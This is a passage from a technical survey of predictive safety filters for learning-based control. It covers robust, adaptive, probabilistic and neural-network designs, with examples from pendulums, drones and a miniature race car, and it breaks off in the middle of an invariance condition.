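The optimization runs again at every step, and the learning controller regains control as soon as it finds a new plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the algorithm satisfies the constraints from any state that has a plan or is in the terminal set. The error was in $\Omega$ when the optimization found the last plan, and the feedback keeps it there, so the real state stays in the tube around the stored plan. The tube lies within the limits. After $N$ steps it ends in the terminal set, where the backup law takes over.

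If the terminal set is invariant for the nominal system and respects the tightened limits, the algorithm needs neither the counter nor the stored plan. The real state at the next step lies in the error set $\Omega$ around $z_1^*$, so a new plan can start at $z_1^*$. The nominal plan contains no disturbance, so the earlier proof of recursive feasibility applies. If the nominal plan must end at a single equilibrium, the terminal set for the real state is $\Omega$ around that point.

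Storing plans remains useful when the optimization takes too much computation or is too unreliable to succeed at every step. *Safety-Aware Dimension Selection for Reduced-Order Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses stored plans for systems without disturbances, and shows that the rest of a certified plan can be used as a backup for up to $N$ consecutive steps before a terminal controller takes over.

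### Enlarging the safe set with old plans

A small terminal set and a short horizon make a filter conservative, as the cart showed. Wabersich and Zeilinger use plans the filter has already computed to enlarge the terminal set during operation. The dynamics are linear and the constraints convex, so if two states each have a valid plan, the average of those plans is valid for the state halfway between them. The same holds for any weighted average. Every state in the convex hull of the earlier states (the smallest convex set that contains them) therefore has a valid plan, and the designer can add the whole hull to the terminal set.

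The variant with an invariant terminal set enlarges that set by adding the nominal states *inside* the old plans. Each added state has an admissible input that leads to the next state of the same plan, which is also in the enlarged set, so the set remains invariant. A new plan can then end on an old one and follow it to the original terminal set, so a short horizon can cover states that would otherwise need a longer one. Racing filters apply a related idea to laps that the car has driven.

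The hull also explicitly describes part of the safe set, which is otherwise only implicit. A learning controller that receives the hull as an input can learn to stay away from the boundary, which may prevent chattering.

### Designing the tube from data

Computing $\Omega$ normally requires knowing the disturbance set $\mathcal{W}$, which is often the hardest thing to determine when the model is identified from data. Wabersich and Zeilinger estimate $\Omega$ directly from measurements. They record a state, an input and the next state, then subtract the model's predicted next state from the measured one. Each difference is a sample of the disturbance, called a *scenario*. A convex optimization then finds the smallest ellipsoid that the error cannot leave under any of the sampled disturbances.

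Disturbances outside the sample can still break the invariance condition, but scenario optimization theory limits the probability of this. For two states and 600 scenarios, the 2018 paper's formula gives a probability of at most 3% for a new disturbance, with a confidence above 99.99%. This holds only if the new disturbance comes from the same distribution as the samples. A bound based on samples spread evenly over the operating range is therefore of little use for a controller that spends most of its time in one corner of that range. The guarantee is also probabilistic, and so weaker than the certain one assumed so far.

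The procedure was tested in simulation on a mass-spring-damper system, using a model whose parameters were about 20% off. The position had to stay within ±1, the velocity between −0.4 and 1, and the input within ±2.5. The proposed input was a sum of two sine waves, chosen to generate informative measurements. Without the filter, the system would have violated its limits within a few steps of starting at position −0.7 and velocity 1. With the filter and a horizon of 20 steps, it stayed within them, and the filter changed the input only near the boundary of the safe set. In a second run with a horizon of 10, the terminal set started as a single point plus the error set and after 115 steps covered a large part of the permitted states.

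This safety requires the nominal plan to keep a margin from the constraints. The published ellipsoid implies margins of 0.15 for the position, 0.29 for the velocity and 1.39 for the input. The nominal plan therefore has to keep the velocity between −0.11 and 0.71, and it may use an input of only 1.1 out of 2.5, with the rest reserved for the feedback.

### One bound for every state

Most of that reserve is unnecessary most of the time. The "disturbance" in this example consists entirely of model error. If the true matrices differ from the model by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, the total disturbance, in the notation of Schoellig and colleagues, is

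$$
\tilde w = \Delta_A\, x + \Delta_B\, u + w ,
$$

which grows with the state and the input. For the mass on the spring, it changes the velocity by −0.07 times the position plus 0.02 times the velocity at each step. In the worst corner of the permitted range this amounts to 0.09, and at the rest position to nothing. But the tube has the same width everywhere, so the filter keeps more than half of the input in reserve even where the model is perfect.

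The main objection to the 2018 scheme is that it assumes the maximum disturbance at all states, and the same objection applies equally to reachability. *From Space to Time* (2025) points out that this assumption can make a value function very conservative when the maximum occurs only in one region. For example, a drone that meets strong gusts only at one street corner would have to fly everywhere as if it were at that corner. Later designs reduce this conservatism by narrowing the bound during operation, choosing better feedback, or letting the bound depend on the state.

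### Learning the parameters during operation

*Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) separates the error caused by unknown physical parameters from the remaining error. The parameters, such as a spring constant or the mass of a load, appear in the model as a vector $\theta$ with a known initial range. Only the remaining error is treated as a disturbance.

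The filter narrows the range of $\theta$ by *set-membership estimation*, which discards every value inconsistent with the measurements. Suppose that $x^+ = x + \theta u + w$, with $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1.5 and $w$ between $-0.1$ and $0.1$. If an input of 0.4 moves the system from 0 to 0.44, then $0.4\,\theta$ must lie between 0.34 and 0.54, so $\theta$ lies between 0.85 and 1.35. This single measurement halves the range, whereas one taken with a very small input would have ruled out nothing.

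If the disturbance bound is correct, the true value always stays within the range, and the range never widens. A state that has a backup plan for the old range also has one for the new range, so learning can enlarge the safe set but never shrink it. The exact set of parameters not yet ruled out can become complicated because each measurement may add new faces to it. The filter therefore encloses the set in a box, which takes two small linear programs per parameter.

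The tube's cross-section keeps one shape, but the optimization now chooses its size at each step of the plan, so the tube can be narrow at the start, where the state is known, and widen later. As in the 2018 scheme, the terminal set only needs to be safe, and the stored plan is the fallback. Didier and colleagues add another fallback, in which the filter solves the problem again over only the steps left in the stored plan. This leaves the learning controller some influence until the filter finds a full-length plan.

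The simulated systems were chains of three and eight masses with unknown springs between them, which gave 6 and 16 state variables. Each run lasted 150 steps of 0.2 s. The table gives the volume of the safe set, estimated from 100,000 random states, as a share of all permitted states.

| Filter | 3 masses | 8 masses |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 scheme, parameter error treated as disturbance | 38% | – |
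| Adaptive, before the first measurement | 62% | 24% |
| Adaptive, after 150 steps | 75% | 48% |
| Adaptive, after 150 steps, with enlarged terminal set | 79% | 53% |

For three masses, the largest gain came from modelling the springs as unknown constants with a tube of variable size, before the filter had learned anything. For eight masses, learning doubled the size of the safe set. The 2018 scheme has no result for eight masses because the error set was too complex to compute. Solving the problem took an average of 6 ms for three masses and 340 ms for eight. The eight-mass filter could not have run in real time on that software because the time step was only 200 ms.

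### Optimizing the feedback together with the plan

The adaptive filter still uses a feedback gain the designer fixed in advance. In the scalar example, a gain of −0.25 would need a state margin of 0.4, while a gain of −1 would need only 0.1. The choice is harder with more states, because the best feedback depends on which limit the system is close to.

Optimizing the gains online looks difficult. The gains multiply an error that itself depends on the gains, which makes the problem nonconvex. *System level synthesis* avoids this by a change of variables. Instead of gains, the optimization chooses the responses themselves: matrices $\Phi$ that specify how far a disturbance will move the state and the input one step later, two steps later and so on. The dynamics impose only linear equations on these matrices. If each disturbance component lies within ±1, a limit of the form $a^\top x_k \le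 b$ becomes

$$
a^\top z_k + \lVert a^\top \Phi_k \rVert_1 \le b ,
$$

where $\Phi_k$ collects the effects on step $k$ of all earlier disturbances, and the norm adds up their worst cases. The whole problem is again a quadratic program, and it finds the plan and its margins at the same time.

In the scalar example, after a disturbance moves the state by 0.1, the fixed gain of −0.5 always halves the deviation at each step. The new filter can instead plan to cancel the deviation in one step when the state is near its limit, or to leave it alone for a while when the plan requires all of the available input.

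Leeman, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis*, tested their filter on a double integrator, a mass that moves without friction under a force. Each disturbance could shift the position and the velocity by up to 0.3, against limits of ±5. With a horizon of 10 steps, the safe set was nearly as large as the largest possible one and much larger than that of the 2018 scheme. The largest corrections to the proposed inputs were also smaller. But even with only two state variables, each optimization problem took an average of 66 ms to solve, compared with 4.8 ms for the 2018 scheme.

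The scheme also has a version that needs no optimization during operation. A single linear program, solved offline, finds the largest box from which a fixed feedback law always returns the system to the box after $N$ steps. The system may leave the box during those steps, but it still satisfies the constraints. The running filter only checks whether the proposed input keeps the next state in the box under every disturbance, which takes 0.03 ms. If the input fails the check, the filter switches to the feedback law. The safe set is smaller than with online optimization, and the filter may intervene more often and more strongly.

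### Robust planners of 2025 and 2026

Leeman and colleagues stress that recursive feasibility doesn't depend on the cost function. A designer can therefore turn a recursively feasible robust MPC controller into a safety filter by replacing its cost function. This makes recent progress on robust MPC relevant to filters, even where nobody has yet built the filter.

Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025) answer the objection about a single bound most directly, in *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*. Their planner linearizes the nonlinear model around the planned path. The error bound at each step has two parts. One is the size of the disturbance, which can vary with the planned state and input. The other covers the linearization error and grows with the square of the tube's width. Because the planner optimizes the path, the feedback and the bound together, it can route the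 plan through regions where the disturbance is small. They prove recursive feasibility for this formulation.

Their fastest results come from a reduced version. In a simulated rocket landing with 17 state variables, one iteration took about 20 ms with time steps of 50 ms, and the rocket landed within its limits. A planner with soft constraints, which allow violations at a penalty, badly violated several limits. But the reduced version used for the rocket had no terminal condition and ignored the linearization error, so the proof doesn't cover it. They ran the full formulation on a cart with a pole, using a general-purpose solver that they describe as extremely slow.

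*Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) moves the computation to a graphics processor. It synthesizes robust controllers for a four-legged robot with 61 state variables and a humanoid with 75 in 20 ms on average. As before, the disturbance may depend on the state, but the margins leave out the linearization error. These results largely remove the 2022 filter's obvious weakness, its speed, but the version with the full proof has yet to run this fast. *Riccati-ZORO* (2025) reduces computation by updating the feedback and the margins heuristically between solver calls, and its code is available in the open-source package acados.

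Other designs assume less knowledge of the system. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) computes certified error sets for a linear system with unknown matrices, and the sets become less conservative as the data become more informative. *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025) combines data with prior physical knowledge and lets the tube change along the plan. In *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026), a least-squares estimator improves the model during operation, with error bounds that hold after finitely many measurements. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) also covers systems whose sensors measure only part of the state, and adds the estimation error to the tube.

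A filter can also estimate the disturbance. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026) uses an observer that provides a current estimate and a bound on its error, so the filter doesn't have to treat a steady wind as unknown. The filter uses control barrier functions, and its feasibility condition applies to one instant at a time rather than to the whole future, as recursive feasibility does.

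All these designs need some bound that holds wherever the system may go. In *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) consider this need the real weakness of safety filters, including predictive ones. Models are least reliable near the limits of performance, where tyres slide, data are scarce and the guarantee matters most. The paper instead certifies a tube around a trusted recovery manoeuvre, inside which any deviation shrinks exponentially. The untrusted controller runs without a filter until the system is about to leave the tube, when the recovery controller takes over. This method repeatedly recovered a full-size autonomous racing car from an aggressive line in the rain.

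The method differs less from a predictive filter than Berrueta and colleagues suggest. Both certify only a backup plan, and the recovery tube also depends on a model, which must be accurate enough throughout the tube. In simulated drone flights, they compared the method with two kinds of CBF filter but not with a predictive filter.

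## A pendulum with a learned model: safety with a stated probability

The robust filters above need a bound on the disturbance before the system starts. A system that learns its model during operation has no such bound for states it has never visited. Data can support only a weaker statement, such as a 95% probability that the next state lies in a certain region. In their December 2018 paper, Wabersich and Zeilinger built a filter on such statements and tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up.

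### The swing-up task

The pendulum hangs from a motorized hinge, at 0° when it points down and 180° when it points up. It has a mass of 0.15 kg and a length of 0.5 m. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 0.74 N·m and the motor delivers only 0.6 N·m, so the motor can't lift the pendulum slowly to the top. According to the published equations, full torque from rest swings the pendulum to about 83° before it falls back, so it has to swing backwards first to gather speed.

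Swinging the pendulum up is difficult because its angle must stay between −60° and 185°, which restricts the backswing and leaves only 5° for overshoot at the top. The learning algorithm ignores these limits. It applies full torque backwards, then full torque forwards, and searches for the switching time that brings the pendulum closest to the top at the end of a 3.5 s episode.

At the start, data exist only for the region around the bottom. The terminal set is also in this region and contains all angles within 30° and speeds within 30°/s, with the motor off. It is safe but not invariant, because a pendulum at 30° that is moving outwards briefly leaves the set, though it stays far from the −60° limit. Every full-length backup plan must return the pendulum to this set within 20 steps, or one second, even from near the top.

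### From data to a confidence region

The model predicts the next angle and speed as weighted sums of nine terms: the first, third and fifth powers of each of the angle, speed and torque. *Bayesian linear regression* starts with a broad probability distribution over the weights and narrows it as data arrive, so every prediction has a standard deviation as well as a mean. The standard deviation is small near the data and grows quickly further away, because an error in the weight of the fifth power of the angle has 44,000 times as much effect at 170° as at 20°.

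To obtain a confidence region, choose a set $\mathcal{C}$ that contains the true weights $\theta$ with probability $p_S$. If the filter plans with the mean weights $\bar\theta$, the possible model errors at state $x$ and input $u$ are

$$
\mathcal{E}(x,u) = \{\, f(x,u;\theta) - f(x,u;\bar\theta) \;:\; \theta \in \mathcal{C} \,\}.
$$

Suppose that $x^+ = x + \theta u$ and that the data give $\theta$ a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then, with a probability of about 95%, $\theta$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the prediction error is at most $0.2\,|u|$. Since $\theta$ doesn't change, it is either in this range at every step or at none, so this one probability covers the whole operation.

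The filter fixes the largest error it can tolerate and requires every step of the plan to stay where $\mathcal{E}(x,u)$ is small enough, because a single error bound would have to cover the unexplored states too. For the pendulum, the standard deviations of the angle (in radians) and the speed (in radians per second) may add up to at most 0.02. The pendulum can go to the edge of the known region only if the whole route back also stays in that region. After each episode, the new measurements improve the model and the region expands.

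### Margins that grow along the plan

Small model errors still accumulate, so the filter tightens its constraints along the plan. At step $i$ it multiplies each limit by $1-\epsilon_i$, where

$$
\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}} .
$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the margin for one step, and $\rho$ describes how well a feedback controller could reduce a deviation from the plan. The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the more slowly deviations shrink. The proof requires only that such a controller exists, and the filter never computes it.

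With the experiment's values of $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, the planned angle must stay below 181° after one step, 149° after ten and 118° after nineteen. After 58 steps, the margin would exceed the permitted range. A longer horizon can shrink the safe set when the model is uncertain, though never when the model is exact.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every choice of $\epsilon$ there is a tolerable model error small enough to keep the system safe with probability $p_S$, provided the first planning problem has a solution. If a later problem has no solution, the filter shortens the horizon one step at a time until the pendulum reaches the terminal set. The theorem doesn't give a practical value for this error. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest drawing many possible models from the distribution, simulating the filter on each and reducing the tolerable error until no violations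 remain.

The pendulum reached the top after eight episodes, or about 30 s, and never violated a limit. The filter intervened less as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning policy broke the limits.

### Safe at each step or safe throughout

A *chance constraint* is a constraint that must hold with at least a stated probability. The pendulum filter uses one that covers all time steps together:

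$$
\Pr\big(x(k)\in\mathbb{X} \text{ and } u(k)\in\mathbb{U} \text{ for all } k\big) \ge p_S .
$$

Many other methods only require $\Pr(x(k)\in\mathbb{X}) \ge p$ for each $k$ separately, which is much weaker. If the steps are independent and each is safe with probability 99%, the probability of no violation in 1,000 steps is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. The pendulum runs at 20 steps per second, so 1,000 steps take 50 s.

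Real steps are rarely independent. If a single wrong weight causes all the violations, most runs will have none and a few will have many, so the probability of a safe run can be close to 99%. A designer who doesn't know how the steps depend on each other has to assume the worst case and add up the steps' probabilities of violation. A 99% chance of 1,000 safe steps then requires a 99.999% chance of safety at each step.

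The stronger constraint is impossible to meet when the noise is unbounded. If new Gaussian noise enters at every step, it will eventually be large enough to push the system past any fixed limit, so the probability of staying safe forever is zero. The pendulum simulation avoids this problem because it has no random noise, only unknown weights.

### Linear systems with unbounded noise

Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, therefore use the constraint for each step. Their scheme keeps the 2018 split into a nominal plan and an error, but the error now has two sources:

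$$
e(k+1) = (A+BK)\,e(k) + w_\theta(k) + w_s(k).
$$

The model error $w_\theta$ stays within a known set with probability $p_\theta$. The noise $w_s$ may be unbounded, so no bounded tube can contain the error with certainty. The scheme replaces the tube with a *probabilistic reachable set*. If the error starts at zero, this set contains it with at least a stated probability at each time step.

Suppose the noise $w$ in the scalar error equation $e^+ = 0.5\,e + w$ from the previous section is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard deviation of the error then levels off at 0.058, so at any step the error lies within ±0.13 with a probability of 98%. A designer who knows the standard deviation of the noise but not its distribution can use Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a wider range of ±0.41 for the same probability.

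For the full problem, the designer computes one set for the model error and another for the noise, then adds them. The sum contains the total error with a probability of at least $p_\theta\,p_s$, where $p_s$ is the probability for the noise set. If each set has a probability of 99%, the sum contains the total error with a probability of at least 98%. The plan's limits shrink by this combined set, as in the robust scheme.

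A large shock could still push the system to a state from which no plan exists. The scheme avoids infeasibility by always starting the new plan at the nominal state that the old plan predicted, wherever the real system is. The noise then has no effect on the planning constraints, and the shifted plan from the usual proof remains valid. The measured state $x(k)$ enters only through the feedback and the objective,

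$$
\min \;\lVert u_{\text{prop}} - v_0 - K(x(k)-z(k)) \rVert ,
$$

where $z(k)$ is the nominal state and $v_0$ the first nominal input. Restarting the plan from the measured state would also invalidate the probability calculation, which assumes that replanning never resets the error.

The theorem guarantees that at every time step the state stays within its limits with probability $p_x$ and the input stays within its limits with probability $p_u$. These probabilities are as seen from the start of operation, averaged over all possible noise. A car that a gust has just pushed to the edge of the road may therefore have less than a 98% chance of staying within its limits at the next step. A chance constraint on the input is also awkward for real hardware, because a steering motor can't exceed its maximum even 2% of the time.

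In the numerical example, a learning algorithm tuned the controller of a simulated car to follow a winding path on a narrow road. The filter used a linear model identified from 30 s of driving, a horizon of 3 s and a probability of 98%. The car had to stay within 1 m of the centre of the road, and the planned path within 0.87 m. The car left the road in many of the 30 episodes without the filter and in none with it. The guarantee would have allowed an average of 36 violations in 1,800 steps (60 per episode), so the margins were conservative.

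### Exploring with a Gaussian process

Both methods so far use a formula with unknown coefficients. A *Gaussian process* doesn't need one. It assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs, and a function called a kernel defines how similar two inputs are. The standard deviation of its prediction is small near the measurements and rises to a preset level far from them.

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, used Gaussian processes in an MPC controller that explores on its own. It has the same kinds of constraint as a safety filter but chooses inputs for the information they yield. The controller starts from a rough model and learns the model's error $g$. If the designer can bound how irregular $g$ is, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

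$$
|\mu(x,u) - g(x,u)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x,u) \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } u,
$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. The factor $\beta$ depends on the assumed bound, the measurement noise and the amount of data.

The controller uses this inequality to build a tube of ellipsoids. At each planned step, it passes the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the dynamics, adds $\beta\sigma$ and a bound on the approximation error, and encloses the result in a new ellipsoid. Since the inequality holds for all states and inputs at once, the probability that the tube contains the true path at every step is at least $1-\delta$. If no new plan exists, the controller follows the old one into a known safe region.

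The test used a pendulum with the same mass and length as the one above but a stronger motor, with a safe region around the upright position. The controller started with 25 measurements from this region and looked for informative states from which it could still return. With a horizon of one step, it could explore only a narrow strip outside the region. Four steps worked best. With five, the last ellipsoid was so large that it was hard to fit into the safe region, which slowed exploration at first.

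Wabersich and Zeilinger object that tubes of this type can become prohibitively large because they multiply worst-case rates of change over many steps, so their own filter uses the simpler growing margins. Gaussian processes also scale poorly to large datasets, so some researchers use neural networks instead.

### An ensemble of neural networks

The 2026 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, by Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, describes UPSi, a filter that uses an ensemble of five networks. Each network predicts the average next state and the variance of the noise around it. The networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce.

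For a single state variable, let $\bar\Sigma$ be the combined noise variance and $\hat\Sigma$ the variance of the five predicted averages. UPSi computes

$$
G = \frac{\bar\Sigma}{\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma},
$$

which is 1 when the networks agree perfectly and approaches 0 when their disagreement far exceeds the noise. With several state variables, the filter uses matrices and averages the diagonal entries of $G$. A state and input belong to the *certain set* if the result is at least $\xi$. With $\xi = 0.9$ and one variable, the networks may differ by at most a third of the noise, measured in standard deviations.

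The plan must stay in the certain set. Without this rule, the optimization could find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong, which is called model exploitation. Inside the set, the filter ignores the remaining disagreement and builds its tube from the noise and linearization error. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this tube contains every reachable state if the networks are unbiased there, never underestimate the noise, and have known limits on how quickly the dynamics and the noise change. In a test on a cart with a pole, the tube contained an approximation of the reachable set from 100,000 simulated trajectories.

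The same ensemble also trains the agent, in a loop:

1. The ensemble learns from initial data, 8,192 steps for the small systems and 65,536 for a drone.
2. The agent acts in the environment through the filter, which adds new data.
3. The ensemble trains again on the larger dataset.
4. The agent practises mostly on trajectories that the ensemble simulates, with one tenth of its training data from the environment.
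5. The filter enlarges its terminal set with states from which it has found reliable plans.

The benchmark version of UPSi omits several parts that the proof requires. It leaves out the linearization error and the feedback, checks certainty only along the nominal plan, and uses soft constraints. If it finds no solution, it follows the last stored plan, and when that runs out, it passes the agent's command through unfiltered.

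The three simulated tasks were a pendulum swing-up, a cart balancing a pole and a drone climbing from 0.5 to 1 m with its roll and pitch within 10°. The comparison included XMPSC (an earlier ensemble filter without a certainty rule) and two learning methods without a filter. UPSi's returns (total rewards) were on par with those of all three. UPSi had fewer violations during training than XMPSC, and the difference was larger for the cart and the drone. The ranges in the table cover eight training runs with different random seeds.

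| | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Trained agent's commands changed, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Trained agent's commands changed, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Time per optimization, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.3–1.7 s | 10–26 s |

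UPSi found solutions more often than XMPSC, even though it intervened more. But it is far too slow for a real drone, which needs many commands per second. It also changed at least 80% of the trained drone agent's commands, although some changes may have been small.

### What filtering does to learning

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filter which overrides so many commands need not hinder learning, although researchers commonly assume that it must. An agent that treats the system and its filter as a single environment can still learn the best policy that satisfies the constraints. In practice, a cautious filter may also reject safe actions, some of which the best policy may need.

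The filter can also slow learning. Many algorithms improve a policy in small steps and need its effects to change smoothly. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues point out that the linear scheme's planning problem is convex, so the filtered command varies continuously with the state and the proposal. In 100 experiments with the simulated car, the filtered controller still learned slightly more slowly and ended slightly worse on average than the unfiltered one, which could leave the road.

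Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, compared agents that trained with and without a predictive filter. A simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight in 5 s, inside position limits 5% smaller than the figure, so it was not allowed to track the figure perfectly. They changed the training in three ways. The filter corrected the agent's commands, each correction reduced the reward by $\alpha$ times its squared size, and every episode started from a state with a backup plan. The highest possible return was 250.

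| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 200 | 222 | 83% | 2.3 ms |
| Unfiltered, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 67% | 2.8 ms |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 1$ | 214 | 31 | 0.2% | 11.6 ms |
| Filtered, $\alpha = 10$ | 211 | 211 | 0.2% | 13.5 ms |

Training with the filter nearly eliminated violations; the few that remained came from soft constraints. The final return was about 2% higher than that of the better unfiltered agent, a gain much smaller than the standard deviation of about 14 points. On a real drone, the filtered agent with $\alpha = 1$ scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for the agent trained with neither a filter nor a penalty and 312 for one trained with a violation penalty of 1.

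Which agent learns faster depends on whether one counts steps or computing time. The plain unfiltered agent needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a return of 200 as agents with filtered actions and safe starting states. But with all three changes, each step took five times as long, so the filtered agent may need about twice the computing time in a fast simulator. In a slower simulation that included the drone's own software, each step took only about 13% longer. Fewer steps matter more on a physical machine, where each step takes flight time and a violation can cause a crash.

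The filtered agent also comes to depend on its filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter, the agent's return with $\alpha = 1$ fell from 214 to 31. With $\alpha = 10$, removing the filter didn't change the average return, but the return varied much more between flights and the agent still violated constraints. Penalizing corrections makes the agent less dependent on the filter, but doesn't make the filter safe to remove.

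### How far to trust the stated probability

Every guarantee in this section assumes the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its 95% regions contain the truth 95% of the time. The experiments support this assumption less well than one might expect from the theorems. In the swing-up, the error limit refers to one standard deviation, and a Gaussian error stays within that range only 68% of the time. The run shows that the mechanism works but doesn't establish a particular value of $p_S$.

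Bayesian regression also assumes that some set of weights reproduces the true dynamics exactly. The pendulum's equation contains a sine, which no fifth-degree polynomial can match exactly. A least-squares fit over a full turn misses it by up to 0.016, which shifts the predicted speed by up to 0.016 rad/s per step, when the total tolerance was 0.02. The computed standard deviation doesn't include this error, and it keeps shrinking with more data even though the error remains.

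For Gaussian processes, the theory gives a formula for $\beta$, but Koller and colleagues set it to 2 because the theoretical value can be too conservative. A value of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 95% for a single Gaussian prediction, whereas the theorem needs a bound that holds for all states at once. The formula depends on how irregular the unknown function is, which the designer must assume.

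UPSi's tubes used probability levels of 70% for the pendulum, 95% for the cart and 40% for the drone. Frauenknecht and colleagues found these values by grid search, so they are tuning parameters more than safety levels. The certain set is also fallible, because five networks trained on similar data can agree and all be wrong. Overestimating the noise raises $G$ and makes the model look more certain, but it also widens the tube.

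Measuring a bound was also difficult on the real drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues recorded a maximum model error of 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. The filter worked in their flights, but its formal guarantee does not cover some errors they had already observed.

A designer can test calibration by counting how often new measurements fall inside the predicted regions, but confirming a high probability takes many tests. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs are unsafe takes about 300 independent runs without a violation. Eight safe episodes, even if treated as independent, only rule out a violation rate above 31% per episode. The tests also cover only states that the system has already visited, while the filter needs accurate uncertainty estimates just beyond them. The designer can approximate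 this by withholding the outermost measurements, training the model on the rest and checking how many of the withheld ones fall inside its predicted regions.

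## A miniature race car: computing the terminal set

The terminal sets so far have been easy to find. For the cart in front of the wall it was a standstill, and for the pendulum a small region at the bottom of the swing. A racing car is harder because ending every plan at a standstill would limit its speed, as it did the cart's. Its terminal set should therefore contain moving states, and the designer has to show that the car can stay on the track from all of them. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) did this in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* for a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car on a track 0.80 m wide. To their knowledge, it was the first experiment with a predictive safety filter on a complex and highly dynamic nonlinear system.

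### Ways to obtain a terminal set

A single equilibrium takes almost no work to compute as a terminal set, but every plan must then reach that exact state at its last step. A periodic orbit, a closed cycle of states, is also invariant because each state on it has an input that leads to the next. Such an orbit suits systems such as aeroplanes, which can circle but can't stop in mid-air.

To get a larger set, designers usually start with a feedback law that steers the system towards an equilibrium. They then look for a *Lyapunov function*, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step under the feedback law. The states where it is below a given level form an invariant set, because the function can't rise above that level. For a linear system, a quadratic function works and the sets are ellipsoids. As with the pendulum's regulator, designers enlarge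 the ellipsoid until it touches a limit on the state or the input.

Polytope iteration instead starts with all the states in which both the state and the feedback law's input are admissible. If the limits are linear, these states form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The algorithm removes every state from which the system would leave the set at the next step, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. This gives the largest invariant set for that feedback law. But each round can add faces, so the method needs a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

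An example in Yan, Tao and colleagues (2026), *MPC as a Copilot*, shows how much the shape of the terminal set matters. The system has two state variables with limits of ±2 and two inputs with limits of ±1. Based on the published parameters, the largest ellipse covers 13% of the permitted states. With the same feedback law, polytope iteration would give a polygon that covers 29%. The iteration would finish in the first round, because the feedback law brings every state at least seven times closer to the equilibrium in one step.

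A car is not a linear system, mainly because of its tyres. The sideways force on a tyre depends on its slip angle $\alpha$, the angle between the direction in which the tyre points and the direction in which it moves. Tearle and colleagues use a simplified form of the standard Pacejka formula,

$$
F = D \sin\big(C \arctan(B\alpha)\big),
$$

in which $B$, $C$ and $D$ are constants for the tyre. The force grows almost in proportion to small slip angles and then levels off. An earlier method for computing polytopes for self-driving cars used a simpler model whose assumptions don't hold in aggressive manoeuvres. Tearle and colleagues instead designed an ellipsoid for a set of linear approximations, then checked it against the nonlinear model.

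### Coordinates that move with the track

The car's model has six state variables: two position coordinates, the heading, the forward speed $v_x$, the sideways speed $v_y$, and the yaw rate $r$ (how fast the heading changes). The inputs are the steering angle and a drive command that accelerates or brakes. A moving car is never at an equilibrium in these coordinates because its position keeps changing.

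Tearle and colleagues therefore replaced position and heading by two quantities relative to the track, the distance $e$ from the centre line and the angle $\mu$ between the car and the track. On a stretch with curvature $c$, these change according to

$$
\dot e = v_x \sin\mu + v_y\cos\mu, \qquad
\dot\mu = r - c\,\frac{v_x\cos\mu - v_y\sin\mu}{1 - c\,e}.
$$

The fraction is the car's speed along the centre line. Multiplying it by $c$ gives the rate at which the track's direction changes as the car moves. The distance driven doesn't appear because a bend of constant curvature is the same all the way round.

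A car that follows the centre line at constant speed is now at an equilibrium. For each curvature, setting all the rates of change to zero gives a steady state and the steering and drive commands that maintain it. Tearle and colleagues calculated 21 steady states for curvatures from −2.5 to 2.5 per metre. At either end of this range, the bend has a radius of 0.4 m, half the width of the track.

### One feedback law and one ellipsoid for every bend

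Let $\bar x$ and $\bar u$ be the deviations of the state and input from the $i$-th steady state. For small deviations, the car follows $\bar x^+ = A_i\bar x + B_i\bar u$, with different matrices for each curvature. The design uses a single feedback law $\bar u = K\bar x$ and a single ellipsoid $\bar x^\top P\bar x \le 1$ for all 21 cases. The ellipsoid keeps its shape, and its centre moves with the curvature. The invariance condition is

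$$
(A_i+B_iK)^\top P\,(A_i+B_iK) - P \;\preceq\; -\big(Q + K^\top R K\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,21,
$$

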